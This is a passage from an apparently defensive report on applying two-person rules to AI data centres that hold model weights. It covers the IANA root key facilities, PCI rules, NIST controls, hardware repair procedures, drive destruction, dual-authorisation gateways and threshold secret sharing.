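### Cameras and remote watchers

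A camera can show that two people stayed together, and its recording can settle disputes about who did what. The PCI Security Standards Council required a guard to watch the live video and compare it with the door records. The clocks on the camera and door systems could differ by no more than two seconds.

Cameras are much less useful for judging the repair itself. In card factories' server rooms, the council banned zoom and any position from which a camera could record typing or a screen, because the footage would contain secrets. A camera that cannot capture a password probably cannot capture a drive's serial number either. The SL5 draft also excludes cameras from Red Zones. If that includes fixed security cameras, a remote watcher could see only the entrances.

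A technician watched only by camera is still working alone, because a remote watcher can call the guards but cannot physically stop the technician from taking a drive. Remote staff are more useful when a technician is under threat. The PCI Security Standards Council required duress buttons in places such as the vault and the staff entrances, with a first response expected within two minutes. A duress button in a server hall would let a coerced technician report the threat before leaving the room.

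### The rooms that hold the internet's root key

The best-documented computing example is the pair of facilities in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, where PTI, working under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), keeps the internet's root signing key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) contains the current rules for the buildings.

The critical equipment must be behind at least four barriers, called tiers, unless two trusted people have it under constant observation. Staff must pass through the lower tiers to reach the higher ones, and each is harder to force than the last. Everyone has to identify themselves individually with at least two factors, one of them a tamper-resistant cryptographic token. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes seven tiers:

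- **Tiers 1 to 3:** the areas between the outside world and the ceremony room.
- **Tier 4:** the ceremony room, where staff use the key.
- **Tier 5:** the safe room, a cage that people can reach only through the ceremony room.
- **Tier 6:** two safes, one for equipment and one for credentials.
- **Tier 7:** the hardware modules that hold the key, and the deposit boxes that hold the credentials for switching them on.

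According to IANA's *Policies and Procedures*, a newer version of the procedure took effect in March 2024, so details such as the number of people needed may have changed. The main requirement, dual occupancy, was already in *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010), a draft from shortly before the first ceremony.

The table gives the entry rules in the 2025 policy.

| Role | Tier 3 | Ceremony room | Safe room |
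|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator, who runs the event | Alone | With an internal witness | With an internal witness |
| System administrator, who maintains the equipment | Alone | With an internal witness | With the ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Internal witness, who attests to what happened | Alone | With either administrator | With the ceremony administrator |
| Safe controller, who opens one of the safes | Escorted | Escorted | Escorted |

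Two authorised people can enter the ceremony room together only if one of them is an internal witness, so the person doing the work always has someone present whose job is to watch. Two system administrators cannot enter together, nor can a ceremony administrator and a system administrator.

For the ceremony room and the safe room, IANA adds that "the same rules apply for occupancy as for entry", so the two administrators cannot stay if the witness leaves. This is presumably one reason a key signing needs at least two internal witnesses. One can go into the cage with the ceremony administrator while the other stays outside with the system administrator.

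The safes divide control further, since the person who can open the equipment safe may not also control the credentials safe. Each deposit box needs two keys, one held by the ceremony administrator and the other by a "crypto officer" from outside the organisation. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers to activate a hardware module and stay while it is active. Under the 2022 procedure, a signing takes at least nine people.

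### Prior notice and lost alarms

Anyone entering a root key facility must first notify the physical access control manager, by email or verbally. The manager tells an outside monitoring company to expect them. The company must treat any entry it detects that the manager has not announced as an intrusion, even if everyone involved has a valid card. It then contacts the building's guards, who must remove whoever is inside or call the police.

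Prior notice to the manager offers some protection against collusion. Two dishonest staff in the right roles could open the doors to the ceremony room, but they would also have to deceive or recruit the manager. They might invent a repair, so the manager needs a way to check that the work is real. In a data centre, the manager could look for a fault report from the monitoring software.

IANA also treats any loss of communication with the monitoring system as an intrusion. Without this rule, a thief could cut the connection before entering and the monitoring company might see only a network fault. The rule also means that every real network fault triggers a callout. These callouts could be easier to handle at a large data centre with guards on site than at a key room in somebody else's building.

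### The person who programs the doors

Whoever programs the access system sets which cards open which doors, and so can defeat most of the other controls. A lone administrator could create an account for an imaginary colleague, carry both cards and appear in the records as two people. They could also switch off the two-person setting for ten minutes and then restore it. Vetting and pairing the technicians who work on the servers would not prevent this, because the administrator may not be one of them.

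PTI deals with this by separating the programming codes from access to the console, which is in the safe room. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) sets out the steps for adding a user:

1. Security staff confirm the person's background check and choose a card, which does not work yet.
2. The access manager approves the request and tells the monitoring company about the planned entry.
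3. The ceremony administrator and an internal witness escort the system administrator and the new user into the safe room.
4. The system administrator enters a PIN and creates the account.
5. The system administrator prints a list of all users and their permissions, which the access manager reviews and keeps.

The two escorts can reach the console, but they are not allowed to hold the programming codes needed to change anything on it. The system administrator, who can make changes, needs the escorts to reach the console. If the escorts also had the codes, they could work together to change the permissions without the administrator.

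IANA gives the escorts no duty beyond escorting, and they may not be able to follow what the administrator types. The administrator also prints the list meant to expose any wrongdoing. A data centre could choose at least one escort who can understand what is on the screen and compare it with the approved request, and have the access system send the list directly to the manager.

Removing a user from the system requires the same three people. If someone leaves a trusted role, security staff collect and destroy the card, but the account may stay on the system until the three are next in the facility for another reason, which could be months later. The delay is tolerable at a site where nobody can enter the inner rooms alone and any unannounced entry triggers a response. At a data centre with daily visits, someone using a former employee's card would attract less attention, so the site needs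 to cancel accounts at once, as the card factory rules required.

PTI keeps its access system in its most protected room, whereas the PCI Security Standards Council banned the access server from the high-security area and put it in the guards' control room or somewhere equally secure, so that production staff could not alter their own permissions. The council's arrangement for card factories suits a busy data hall better, because staff and permissions change often and nobody should have to enter the hall to update them. Because this arrangement gives the guards more power, the council required two people to control the assignment of badges, banned off-site access to the system, and required a monthly review of changes by a senior manager who had not made them. A data centre that follows this model should also require two people for each change to the door settings.

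### Fire, illness and changing shifts

A locked door can trap people. IANA requires every door on the access system to lock when the power fails, but also requires compliance with local fire regulations. A door can meet both requirements if it stays locked from the outside and opens mechanically from the inside. FEMA's *Can Locking Devices Be Installed on Safe Room Door Handles?*, US government guidance on storm shelters, recommends exit doors that work from inside without keys, special knowledge or effort. A data centre's building code will have its own version of this rule.

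iDigHardware notes that vestibules often use electromagnetic locks, which hold a door only while they have power. If the power fails and the locks have no battery, the door can be opened from either side. A latch that keeps the door locked from the outside but opens with an inside handle avoids this problem. The vestibule also needs a way to release people trapped between its doors.

Batteries keep entry controls running for only a limited time during a power failure. PTI's access and monitoring system must be able to run on its own for at least 30 minutes, while the card factory rules required 48 hours. If the power is out for longer, guards have to count people by hand, so a site should keep a paper list of who may enter and practise using it.

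Fire exits must let people leave alone, because nobody should have to wait for a partner before escaping. A technician could exploit this by setting off the fire alarm, waiting for the partner to run, and following a minute later with a drive. Exit alarms show guards which door opened but do not stop anyone. The exits can lead to a fenced assembly area, where guards account for everyone and check what people are carrying once they are safe. After an evacuation, the site should treat the hall as unattended until a pair has inspected it.

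Because rescuers may need to get in when the electronics have failed, all doors in the root key facilities also have ordinary keyed locks. Using a key always triggers an alarm. According to IANA, the building's operator has one key. The other is in a sealed tamper-evident bag in secure storage nearby, where only the security team and one trusted alternate can get it. One dishonest guard could therefore enter alone, but would set off the alarm.

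If a technician collapses, the occupancy count stays at two although only one person can keep watch. The card factory rules required an alarm in the guards' control room if nobody moved for 15 minutes, but the healthy partner's movements would stop that alarm from sounding. The partner needs a wired telephone or alarm button within reach, especially in a Red Zone, where the SL5 draft bans wireless devices. The partner should give first aid and not continue the repair, and the site should later inspect the equipment as it would after any other lapse.

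If one partner has to leave, both people can stop work, close the cabinet and go out together, or they can wait for a replacement. On long jobs, a third qualified person lets work continue when someone needs the toilet. At shift change, the new pair should enter before the old one leaves, so the vestibule and the counter must allow four people inside for a short time. The overlap also lets the old pair show the new one which panels are open and which parts are missing.

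### How much of this suits a data hall

PTI can use elaborate entry rules because it seldom needs to enter. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that ceremonies usually take place four times a year, across both sites. In April 2020 staff signed enough material for three quarters at once and did not hold another ceremony until the following February. The schedules also allow for delays. For IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, held in Culpeper in April 2026, organisers kept the next day free in case they could not go ahead.

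IANA's physical security policy requires PTI to be able to hold a ceremony "well within 30 days notice", while its key management policy specifies "at least 30 days' notice", which sets no upper limit. Neither would work for a large AI cluster, which may need repairs every day. PTI can wait because each site has duplicate equipment and the other site can take over. An AI company is unlikely to keep a second cluster idle as a backup.

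Alarm repairs at the root key facilities are a closer match. According to the physical security policy, these repairs need access at any hour, so PTI also has to find the right combination of people at short notice. At the ceremony-room level, this means a system administrator and an internal witness, the same number of people a data centre would send. A repair in the safe room takes three people, and IANA's 2022 procedure requires at least four for maintenance on equipment from the safe. If a data centre sent four people to each of 5,000 repairs a year, and each repair lasted 1.5 hours, the work would take 30,000 staff hours, or about 17 full-time staff, compared with about eight if it sent pairs.

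Scripts are also a poor fit for maintenance. Staff follow a written script at each ceremony, and witnesses attest to it. Yet one crypto officer wrote for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first without an exception in their two years in the role. If a rehearsed event with a month's preparation usually departs from its script, technicians tracing an unknown fault will do so more often.

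A vestibule can handle much more traffic than a key room produces. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 passages a year would occupy the vestibule for less than half an hour a day. The table sorts the main features by where they are practical, assuming a hall with several repairs a day and a cage or cabinet that staff open a few times a month.

| Feature | Hall of racks | Cage or cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Two-credential entry | Yes | Yes |
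| Interlocking vestibule | Yes, if it admits pairs and parts have another route | Usually too large |
| Occupancy count | Yes, preferably for each aisle | Yes, and the two can easily see each other |
| Prior notice | Minutes ahead, taken from the work order | Days ahead, with a named reason |
| Lost contact treated as intrusion | Yes, with guards on site | Yes |
| Split combinations | No, use electronic locks | Yes |
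| Three or more roles for each visit | Only for changes to the access system | Yes, for rare work on keys |

PTI's restriction on which roles may enter together is the easiest feature to copy, because a site can add it to the software of an existing two-credential door. The door could refuse two people with incomplete vetting, or a manager and someone who reports to them. It could also check both names against the work order and the list of people qualified for that job, which would automate part of the competence condition. Someone would have to keep those lists accurate, and changing them should require two people, like changing the door settings.

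## Carrying out a hardware repair under the rule

Two qualified people can split a repair into two roles. One, the doer, handles the equipment, while the other, the watcher, reads out each step and checks it. The pair would give little protection if both worked inside the server at once.

This section uses the example of a failed accelerator tray in a restricted hall. The tray is a unit that slides out of the rack and holds four accelerators and two solid-state drives. No standard sets out the full procedure, which is an illustration that combines rules from NIST, the SL5 draft, the Air Force and the root key facilities with some practical additions.

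### What the published controls require

NIST SP 800-53 requires organisations to approve and monitor all maintenance, and to check afterwards that any security control the work could have affected still functions. A good maintenance record lists the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and any escort, and the parts removed or replaced. Anyone who supervises a technician who lacks the required access authorisation must be competent in the work.

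None of the maintenance controls requires a second person when an authorised technician does an ordinary repair. The media family includes an optional control that requires two technically qualified people to wipe or destroy storage media together. FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)*, a list from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, does not assign this control to any of the programme's classes. A cloud provider could therefore meet the most demanding class and still let an employee destroy a drive alone.

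Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no sections on maintenance or media, so a site that follows it must rely on NIST's text for both. NIST (2025) focused its latest release, 5.2.0, on software updates and patches and left the 2020 wording on physical repairs unchanged.

### The steps and what each could expose

The pair completes the first four steps before entering the hall.

| Step | Wrong act it could expose | What the watcher must know |
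|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the work order, which neither of them wrote alone | Inventing a fault to reach a chosen server | Which tray the fault report points to |
| 2. Read the expected result | Adding a change and calling it part of the repair | What a healthy server reports |
| 3. Check the new tray and drives against the store's record | Fitting an altered tray | Where the serial numbers are |
| 4. Inspect and count the tools | Bringing in a hidden storage device | Which tools the job needs, and which can hold data |
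| 5. Confirm that the workload has moved and the tray has no power | Copying data from live memory | Which indicator shows that the power is off |
| 6. Compare the server's seal with the record | Hiding earlier tampering | The recorded number and the look of an intact seal |
| 7. Take out the failed tray and its drives | Removing a healthy tray, or pocketing a drive | The slot number and how many drives to expect |
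| 8. Fit the new tray and reconnect it | Adding a device, or joining the wrong networks | Which cable belongs in which port |
| 9. Verify the tray's identity and firmware | Using a substitute tray or altered software | The expected values and where the result came from |
| 10. Turn protections back on | Leaving a sensor or alarm off | What the pair turned off |
| 11. Close and seal the server | Reopening it later without a trace | How the seal fits, and its number |
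| 12. Count tools and parts | Leaving a device behind, or taking a part out | The opening count |
| 13. Lock up the old drives, then destroy them | Swapping a drive for a dummy | The serial numbers, and what full destruction looks like |
| 14. Sign the hand-back | Hiding an unfinished or extra change | Whether the result matches the order |

### Preparing the job

A planner outside the pair writes the work order from the monitoring software's fault report, and a hardware engineer approves it. The order names the doer and the watcher and states the expected result. For this job, the expected result might be four accelerators with the listed identities, the approved firmware, two blank drives and no other change. If the pair later finds an unexpected network connection, they cannot dismiss it as part of the repair.

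The order also contains the script that the watcher will read. Data centres call a detailed script like this a method of procedure. Weinschenk (2025) argues in *AI-generated operating procedures carry a safety risk*, a briefing for the data centre standards organisation Uptime Institute, that such documents need site-specific details and that staff should test them in walk-throughs. Those details help the watcher as much as the doer. If the script gives a cable's formal label but everyone on site knows it by its colour, the watcher may not notice the doer pulling the wrong one.

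A bad script can also mislead both people. Weinschenk describes a 2017 outage at GitLab, a software development platform, in which the instructions did not explain that one tool could appear unresponsive while working normally. Staff assumed it had failed, tried to fix the problem by hand and accidentally deleted the main database. A second person reading the same instructions might well have made the same assumption. In the institute's 2025 survey, 55 percent of 630 respondents would let AI write text for operating procedures. Two people should review every change to the script, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, because an honest pair would probably carry out a harmful step that looked routine.

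For the new tray, a site can copy the way the root key facilities accept a hardware module. On delivery, staff compare the module's serial number and the number on its tamper-evident bag with information the manufacturer sent separately. After testing the module, they seal it in a new bag and log that bag's number. They check the numbers against the log before first use, according to IANA. The separate message matters because a thief who swapped the module in transit could also forge the paperwork in the box. For the same reason, the watcher should get the tray's numbers directly from the store's record, not from a list the doer brought.

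Thiergart and colleagues also recommend that organisations test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding a fault in the whole design, but poorly for finding one altered tray. A site that tests one tray in 20 has a 95 percent chance of missing it.

Tools need similar care, because a diagnostic device can carry malicious code in or data out. NIST calls for staff to inspect tools for unauthorised changes and to scan diagnostic media before use. If a tool may hold the organisation's data, staff must confirm that it holds none, wipe or destroy it, keep it on site, or get explicit permission to remove it. The simplest arrangement is to keep a set of tools in the hall permanently. Many barcode scanners use a radio link, which the SL5 draft would not allow in a Red Zone, so the pair may have to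 use a wired scanner or read serial numbers aloud.

Before the pair enters, remote operators move the workload to another server, delete the encryption keys for the tray's drives and shut the tray down. The watcher should still check at the rack that the tray's power is off, because a blank screen does not prove that it is, and the accelerators' main memory is cleared only once it loses power.

### Working on the open server

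The watcher reads one step. The doer points to the part, reads its label aloud and waits for the watcher to agree before touching it. The watcher then marks the step as done. This is slow, but it gives the watcher a chance to stop a mistake before it happens, and makes it harder for the doer to pass off a deliberate wrong act as an accident.

The watcher carries the script but no tools. Both people must be able to see the open chassis and the removed parts throughout, because the watcher could also steal a part. A doer leaning into a rack would not notice the watcher pocketing a drive from the floor behind them. Removed parts should therefore go on a marked mat between the two people.

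Server halls are often too loud for people to hear each other through ear protection. Wireless headsets would break the SL5 draft's rules, so the pair may need wired headsets, or printed cards and hand signals. If a tray takes two people to lift, nobody is free to watch as it leaves the rack. A mechanical lift or a third qualified person solves this.

Either person may stop the job at any time without proving that something is wrong. At the root key facilities, the ceremony administrator alone decides how to handle an unplanned event, after consulting the internal witness, and staff treat every such event as an incident. This suits a ceremony with many observers, but in a server hall with only two people, it would let the person doing the repair overrule the person watching. If the two cannot agree, they should close the server and let a supervisor outside the pair decide.

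The two can swap roles between servers, but they should keep the same roles throughout a repair, so that the record shows clearly who did each step and who checked it.

### Checking and sealing the server

Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy, so the site also needs proof from the hardware itself. Thiergart and colleagues would require accelerators to support remote attestation, which works as follows:

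1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records a digital fingerprint of the firmware it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key.
4. A separate computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.

The watcher should read the result from that separate computer, because a doer could make a laptop display anything. An administrator chooses which firmware to approve, and that choice needs its own dual authorisation. Attestation also does little to detect hardware added around the chip, such as a tap on a cable, so the pair must inspect the tray and its connections before closing the server.

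The pair then restores every protection it turned off, working from a list made when they were turned off. In a Weight Enclave, the rack may be one of those protections. The SL5 draft requires shielded enclosures there to stop attackers from picking up radio emissions that reveal what the machines are doing. An open door defeats the shielding, so the pair should check that the door closes properly and that nothing is caught in it.

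Both people read the new seal's number and sign the record. As in the U.S. Air Force, someone who does not install seals should store them. Practice repairs need their own seals. The Air Force requires training seals to be easy to tell from real ones so that nobody can take one from a classroom and use it on live equipment.

The site also has to decide what to seal. A hall with 500 racks and 18 trays in each would need 9,000 seals to cover every tray. At 10 seconds per seal, a pair would take 25 hours to check them all, or 50 hours of labour. Sealing only the rack doors cuts the check to about an hour and a half, but every repair then breaks a seal that also protects 17 other trays. Door seals are probably the better choice where repairs are rare, and tray seals where staff open the same racks every week.

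Before leaving, the pair counts everything again. They should take out one tray and two drives, the same as they brought in, and the same number of tools. If a screwdriver is missing, both stay until they find it or a supervisor takes over. An operator outside the pair compares the server's condition with the expected result and returns the server to service only when both technicians have signed.

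### Destroying the removed drives

A failed solid-state drive is hard to erase reliably. NIST explained in its July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* that overwriting does not work on damaged media and can miss parts of a flash drive. A drive might have 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900, so old data could survive in the other 124. Built-in erase commands cover more of the drive, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. Magnetic erasure should never be the only method for flash memory. The final edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 guide that September.

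Large cloud operators combine tracking with erasure or destruction. Google uses barcodes and asset tags to track every hard drive from acquisition to destruction. It also lists a crusher room as the sixth layer of its data centre security. An older article in Data Center Knowledge described a steel piston that punctured each wiped drive before it went into an industrial shredder, and said robots were taking over the handling.

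Google Cloud used to destroy every device that failed verification. It has since moved towards cryptographic erasure, which means deleting the key that decrypts a drive, with independent checks that the key is gone. Cryptographic erasure saves usable drives, and it works on a broken drive if the key was stored elsewhere. It does not help if an attacker has already copied the key. A site that expects a foreign intelligence service to target it should delete the key before the pair removes the drive, and then destroy the drive too.

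A dishonest technician could swap a drive for a similar one on the way from the server to the crusher. NIST recommends a named custodian for media in transit outside controlled areas, which makes one person responsible but also leaves that person alone with the drive. Under the two-person rule, the pair carries the drives together to a container with two locks. When a pair later opens the container to destroy the drives, they check each serial number against the record and watch each drive go into the crusher. They need to know where the memory chips are, because a single hole through a drive can miss some of them. NIST notes that having two qualified people also protects against false claims that a drive has been wiped.

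The failed tray is a harder case because the manufacturer may want it back. NIST requires explicit approval and the removal of specified information before equipment leaves for repair, but it lists flash memory built into circuit boards among the media that resist erasure. The site can negotiate a contract that does not require returns, or use a repair workshop it trusts as much as the hall. Otherwise it may have to destroy an expensive tray still under warranty.

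### What the second person adds to a 90-minute job

The times below are assumptions for a job that takes one technician 90 minutes. A site should replace them with measurements from practice repairs.

| Part of the job | One technician (minutes) | Pair (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and work order | 10 | 12 |
| Checking parts and tools | 5 | 10 |
| Entering the hall | 5 | 5 |
| Confirming that the tray is clear and off | 10 | 12 |
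| Checking the seal and removing the old tray | 15 | 19 |
| Fitting the new tray | 15 | 18 |
| Verifying identity, firmware and protections | 10 | 12 |
| Closing and sealing | 5 | 8 |
| Counting, storing drives, leaving and signing | 15 | 19 |
| **Total** | **90** | **115** |

The checks add 25 minutes to the repair. Both people are present throughout, so the labour rises from 90 minutes to 230. Most of the increase is the watcher's time during the repair itself.

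A site that planned its staffing from the repair time alone would hire too few people. The earlier estimate of 7,500 extra hours for 5,000 repairs was based on a pair taking no longer than one technician. At 115 minutes each, the repairs need about 11,700 extra hours, or six to seven more people. One pair working around the clock could not keep up, because the repairs would take almost 9,600 hours and a year has only 8,760. If three repairs shared one briefing, entry and exit, the total would fall to about 7,600 hours.

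Destroying drives takes little staff time by comparison. If two people spend half an hour a day emptying the drive container, the second person's time adds up to about 180 hours a year, or a tenth of a full-time job.

### When a manufacturer's engineer does the repair

The engineer does the repair while the two site technicians watch. One reads the script and watches the engineer's hands, and the other keeps track of parts, tools and removed drives. If either technician leaves to fetch something, the engineer stops work.

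Before a technician without the necessary clearance begins work, NIST also requires staff to clear all the system's temporary memory, then remove the permanent storage or disconnect and secure it. If they cannot, the organisation must define other safeguards. FedRAMP's *Maintenance (MA)* requires this step only in Class D, whereas Class C requires just the qualified escort. An AI company should follow the stricter version, since an escort may not recognise a command that copies data.

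The engineer's laptop is often the biggest risk. It may hold logs or memory contents from the failed server, which the manufacturer will want for diagnosing the fault. The site can provide its own laptop with the manufacturer's software and keep that laptop in the hall afterwards. If the engineer needs a log, two people can review the file before releasing it. NIST also suggests temporary credentials that work once or for a very short time, so that the engineer cannot log in again.

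### Shift changes and absent partners

A pair should not start a 115-minute job 90 minutes before their shift ends. If a repair overruns anyway, all four people use the overlap between shifts to go through the script to the current step, count the tools and parts, and sign the handover. A ten-minute handover uses 40 minutes of labour, which is still less than taking the server apart again to find out what the first pair did. Alternatively, shifts can be staggered so that only one person changes at a time. Somebody who has seen the whole job is then always present, although the newcomer still needs a briefing.

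If one partner is called away mid-repair, a half-removed tray can leave the server open. The script should therefore mark safe stopping points, such as when the old tray is out and its drives are in the locked container. At one of these points, the pair can close the chassis, apply a temporary numbered seal and leave together. The control room should confirm any call that asks one of them to leave, since an accomplice could make the call to leave the other alone with the server.

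If the partner has to leave at once, the remaining technician should stop touching the equipment, walk to the entrance and report being alone. Site staff then inspect the server before anyone resumes work.

### An urgent fault during a training run

The pressure to send in one person is strongest when a fault stops an expensive job. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. If the software can carry on without the failed tray, only four accelerators sit idle for the extra 25 minutes a pair needs, which costs about $3. If the whole run stops, the same delay costs about $8,300, and waiting 45 minutes for an on-call partner costs another $15,000.

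These sums are large enough for a manager to want an exception, but they are small compared with the cost of losing the model. Lost computing time should not count as an emergency, but it is a reason to prepare. NIST advises organisations to arrange support and spare parts for important components in advance. Having spare trays that have already passed acceptance checks saves more time in a crisis than skipping the watcher would.

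The pair can leave the old drives in the locked container and put off the full report until morning. They must check the server's identity and firmware before it rejoins the run, because it will receive model weights as soon as it does.

### Who may suspend the rule, and what to inspect afterwards

Anyone present may break the rule to protect a life, and nobody should need permission. If a coolant pipe bursts over live power equipment and one technician falls, the partner may have to leave to get help, or a rescuer may have to enter alone. Weinschenk advises limiting emergency procedures to the most crucial information, because people under stress struggle to remember long instructions. A card by the door could list three steps: get people out, call the control room, and shut off the power and coolant from outside.

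If a leak threatens only equipment, operators can shut down the affected machines from outside and wait for a pair. The SL5 draft's presence rule has no emergency exception, so a site must write its own. A site could reasonably require the duty security manager and the operations manager to agree on any suspension of the rule when no one is in danger. Neither should be the person going in. They would record the reason, area and end time of the suspension. They should refuse to suspend the rule if they cannot cut the power to machines that hold weights.

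Like the Air Force, the site can decide what to inspect by asking what a lone person had the opportunity to reach. Two people who were not in the hall during the suspension carry out the inspection:

1. They use the door and occupancy records to work out who was alone, where and for how long.
2. They compare every seal within reach with the record.
3. They count the drives, trays and tools, and look for added cables or devices.
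4. They check the identity and firmware of any server with a broken or missing seal before it returns to service.
5. They confirm that alarms, sensors and locks are working again.

Checking the seals in an aisle of 20 racks, each with 18 sealed trays, takes about an hour. If the inspectors cannot rule out tampering with a part, the site should replace it. Under a similar IANA principle, staff should treat smartcards that hold shares of a recovery key as compromised if there is too little evidence of unbroken custody.

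An inspection may find a missing drive or an altered server, but it may not reveal that somebody copied data. Administrators should therefore replace any keys that anyone left alone in the hall could have reached, and check the machines' logs for unusual transfers. The best protection is to cut power to the accelerators as people leave the hall. The training run loses any unsaved work, but nobody is left alone with running machines that hold the weights in memory.

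## Applying the rule to remote and administrative maintenance

A guard at the door of the hall would not notice an administrator misusing remote access to the servers inside. After two technicians replace a tray correctly, an administrator in another city can undo their work by using the server's management controller to install different firmware or restart the machine from a disk image on their own laptop. With enough privileges, the administrator can also obtain the keys that decrypt the weights and delete the log entries showing that they did so.

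The SL5 draft limits where a remote administrator could work. Its protected network has no connection to outside networks, so nobody could log in from home. Remote administrators would have to work from an office in another Red Zone, linked by an encrypted line. The second person might be busy at another desk there, so the site also needs a control in the computers themselves.

### Dual authorisation in NIST's catalogue and the SL5 draft

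NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, contains a dual authorisation control, AC-3(2). An organisation lists its sensitive commands and other actions, and its systems must block them until two authorised people approve. Because each organisation chooses what to list, a company that protected only one command could arguably comply. For an AI data centre, a useful list would include changing firmware, releasing keys, copying weights, deleting logs and changing who may approve requests.

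Software can rotate approvers, as NIST advises, by picking one at random for each request. With ten eligible approvers, a dishonest administrator has a one in ten chance of getting a particular accomplice. If the administrator can cancel and resubmit the request, the chance rises to about 65 percent over ten attempts. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the same approver.

NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A site can let one person take actions that reduce danger, such as disconnecting a server or cancelling a colleague's access, but require two people to reverse them. One person could also use a shutdown command for sabotage, so the site might limit the command to a few racks unless there is a fire or a leak.

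Emergency accounts are a common way around dual authorisation. NIST acknowledges that activating one may bypass the normal authorisation process, and offers an optional control that disables such accounts automatically after a set time. An administrator who can open an emergency account alone can bypass dual authorisation at will. Opening the account should at least alert someone outside the team immediately.

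AC-3(2) requires the two people to be authorised but does not mention their skill. A related control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires both people to have the expertise to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements the approved one, and makes both accountable for it. A site should apply this stricter condition to every command on its list.

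The draft by Thiergart and colleagues emphasizes operations that involve protected models or their keys. It requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on weights, so two ordinary administrators could not approve a copy by themselves. The draft calls for technical enforcement, either by splitting a cryptographic secret between people or by using software that collects the approvals.

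The criteria for custodians are still changing. In its online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes the SenL system as one of two possible ways to vet people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. The other is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears them. A company that chose the partnership would need to decide which of its cleared staff would act as custodians.

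### From the request to the log

Suppose an administrator wants to install new firmware on the management controllers of 40 servers. No standard prescribes the whole sequence, but a site could do it as follows:

1. The administrator submits the exact command, the names of the 40 servers and a digital fingerprint of the firmware file.
2. An approver opens the request on a different computer, compares the fingerprint with one obtained separately from the manufacturer, and checks the server names against the work order.
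3. Both people sign the same request, each with a secret key in their own hardware token.
4. A gateway, the computer through which all administrative commands must pass, checks that two different people signed identical text. It then creates a credential that works for that command, on those servers, for 30 minutes.
5. The gateway runs the command and sends a record to a log on a separate system.

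The fingerprint prevents the administrator from swapping the file after approval. If the request described the job only as "update the firmware", the administrator could get approval and then install a different file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint, which the gateway would reject. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the manufacturer released, so the approver would still miss malicious code that the manufacturer had included.

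The approver needs a separate computer because malicious software on the administrator's laptop could display a harmless request while submitting a different one. For the same reason, the approver should not review the request on a shared screen.

Many companies already record approvals in a ticketing system. This is weaker if the servers accept commands without checking the ticket, because an administrator who knows a permanent password can skip the approval. The gateway doesn't offer much protection until the site removes such passwords or locks them away under two-person control.

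The log also needs protection from both people. NIST has an optional control that requires dual authorisation to move or delete audit records. Its separation-of-duties control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, keeps staff who administer access from also administering audit functions. A site can also include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Removing an entry would then break the chain of fingerprints, and a copy held by another team would show where.

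The gateway's administrator could bypass the two-person rule by creating a fake approver. Changes to the gateway therefore also need two approvals, including one from outside the team that runs it.

### Any three of seven

A gateway enforces dual authorisation through software, which somebody might alter. For the most valuable keys, a site can instead divide the key mathematically so that no single person has enough of it to use. The payment card industry's definitions, as reproduced by the compliance website SECURITM, distinguish split knowledge from dual control. Under split knowledge, each person's component reveals nothing about the key or the other components. Under dual control, using the key takes at least two people, none of whom can use another's password or token.

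If a key has two components and both are required, one lost component or one sick colleague makes the key unusable. A threshold scheme avoids this by creating more shares than are needed to use the key. In a 3-of-7 scheme, seven people hold one share each, and any three of them can use the key. If each holder is available 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least three will be available about 99.5 percent of the time. Both holders of a two-component key would be available only 64 percent of the time.

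The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a curve. Take the secret number 5 and the curve y = 5 + 3x + 2x². Its height is 5 where x is zero, and each holder receives the height at a different point:

| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share (y) | 10 | 19 | 32 | 49 | 70 | 95 | 124 |

Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the secret, which is the curve's value at zero. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two holders cannot do this, because for every possible secret a curve of this type passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, so that two shares give no information about the secret.

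The number of shares needed to rebuild a key equals the number of people needed only if each person holds one share. SECURITM's *PIN Security Requirements*, a copy of the card industry's rules for protecting PINs, gives the example of a 3-of-5 scheme in which one custodian may have two shares. Two people can then rebuild the key. Under the rules, shares that a person used to hold also count, since a custodian who hands over a share may have kept a copy. A site that reassigns shares whenever people change jobs should periodically create a new set and make the old shares useless.

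Rebuilding the key creates another weakness, because the whole key then exists on one computer and whoever controls that computer can copy it. In some newer schemes, each holder produces part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts without assembling the key. Neither approach controls what happens after the holders approve, so if three custodians unlock the weights for a legitimate transfer, an administrator could still make a second copy.

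### Approving a request and watching the work

An administrator's session may include much more than the request the approver saw. Suppose an administrator gets approval to spend an hour tracing a network fault. A command line also lets that person read files, open connections and create new accounts, none of which appears in the request. The approver could review the request honestly and competently and still not know what the administrator did.

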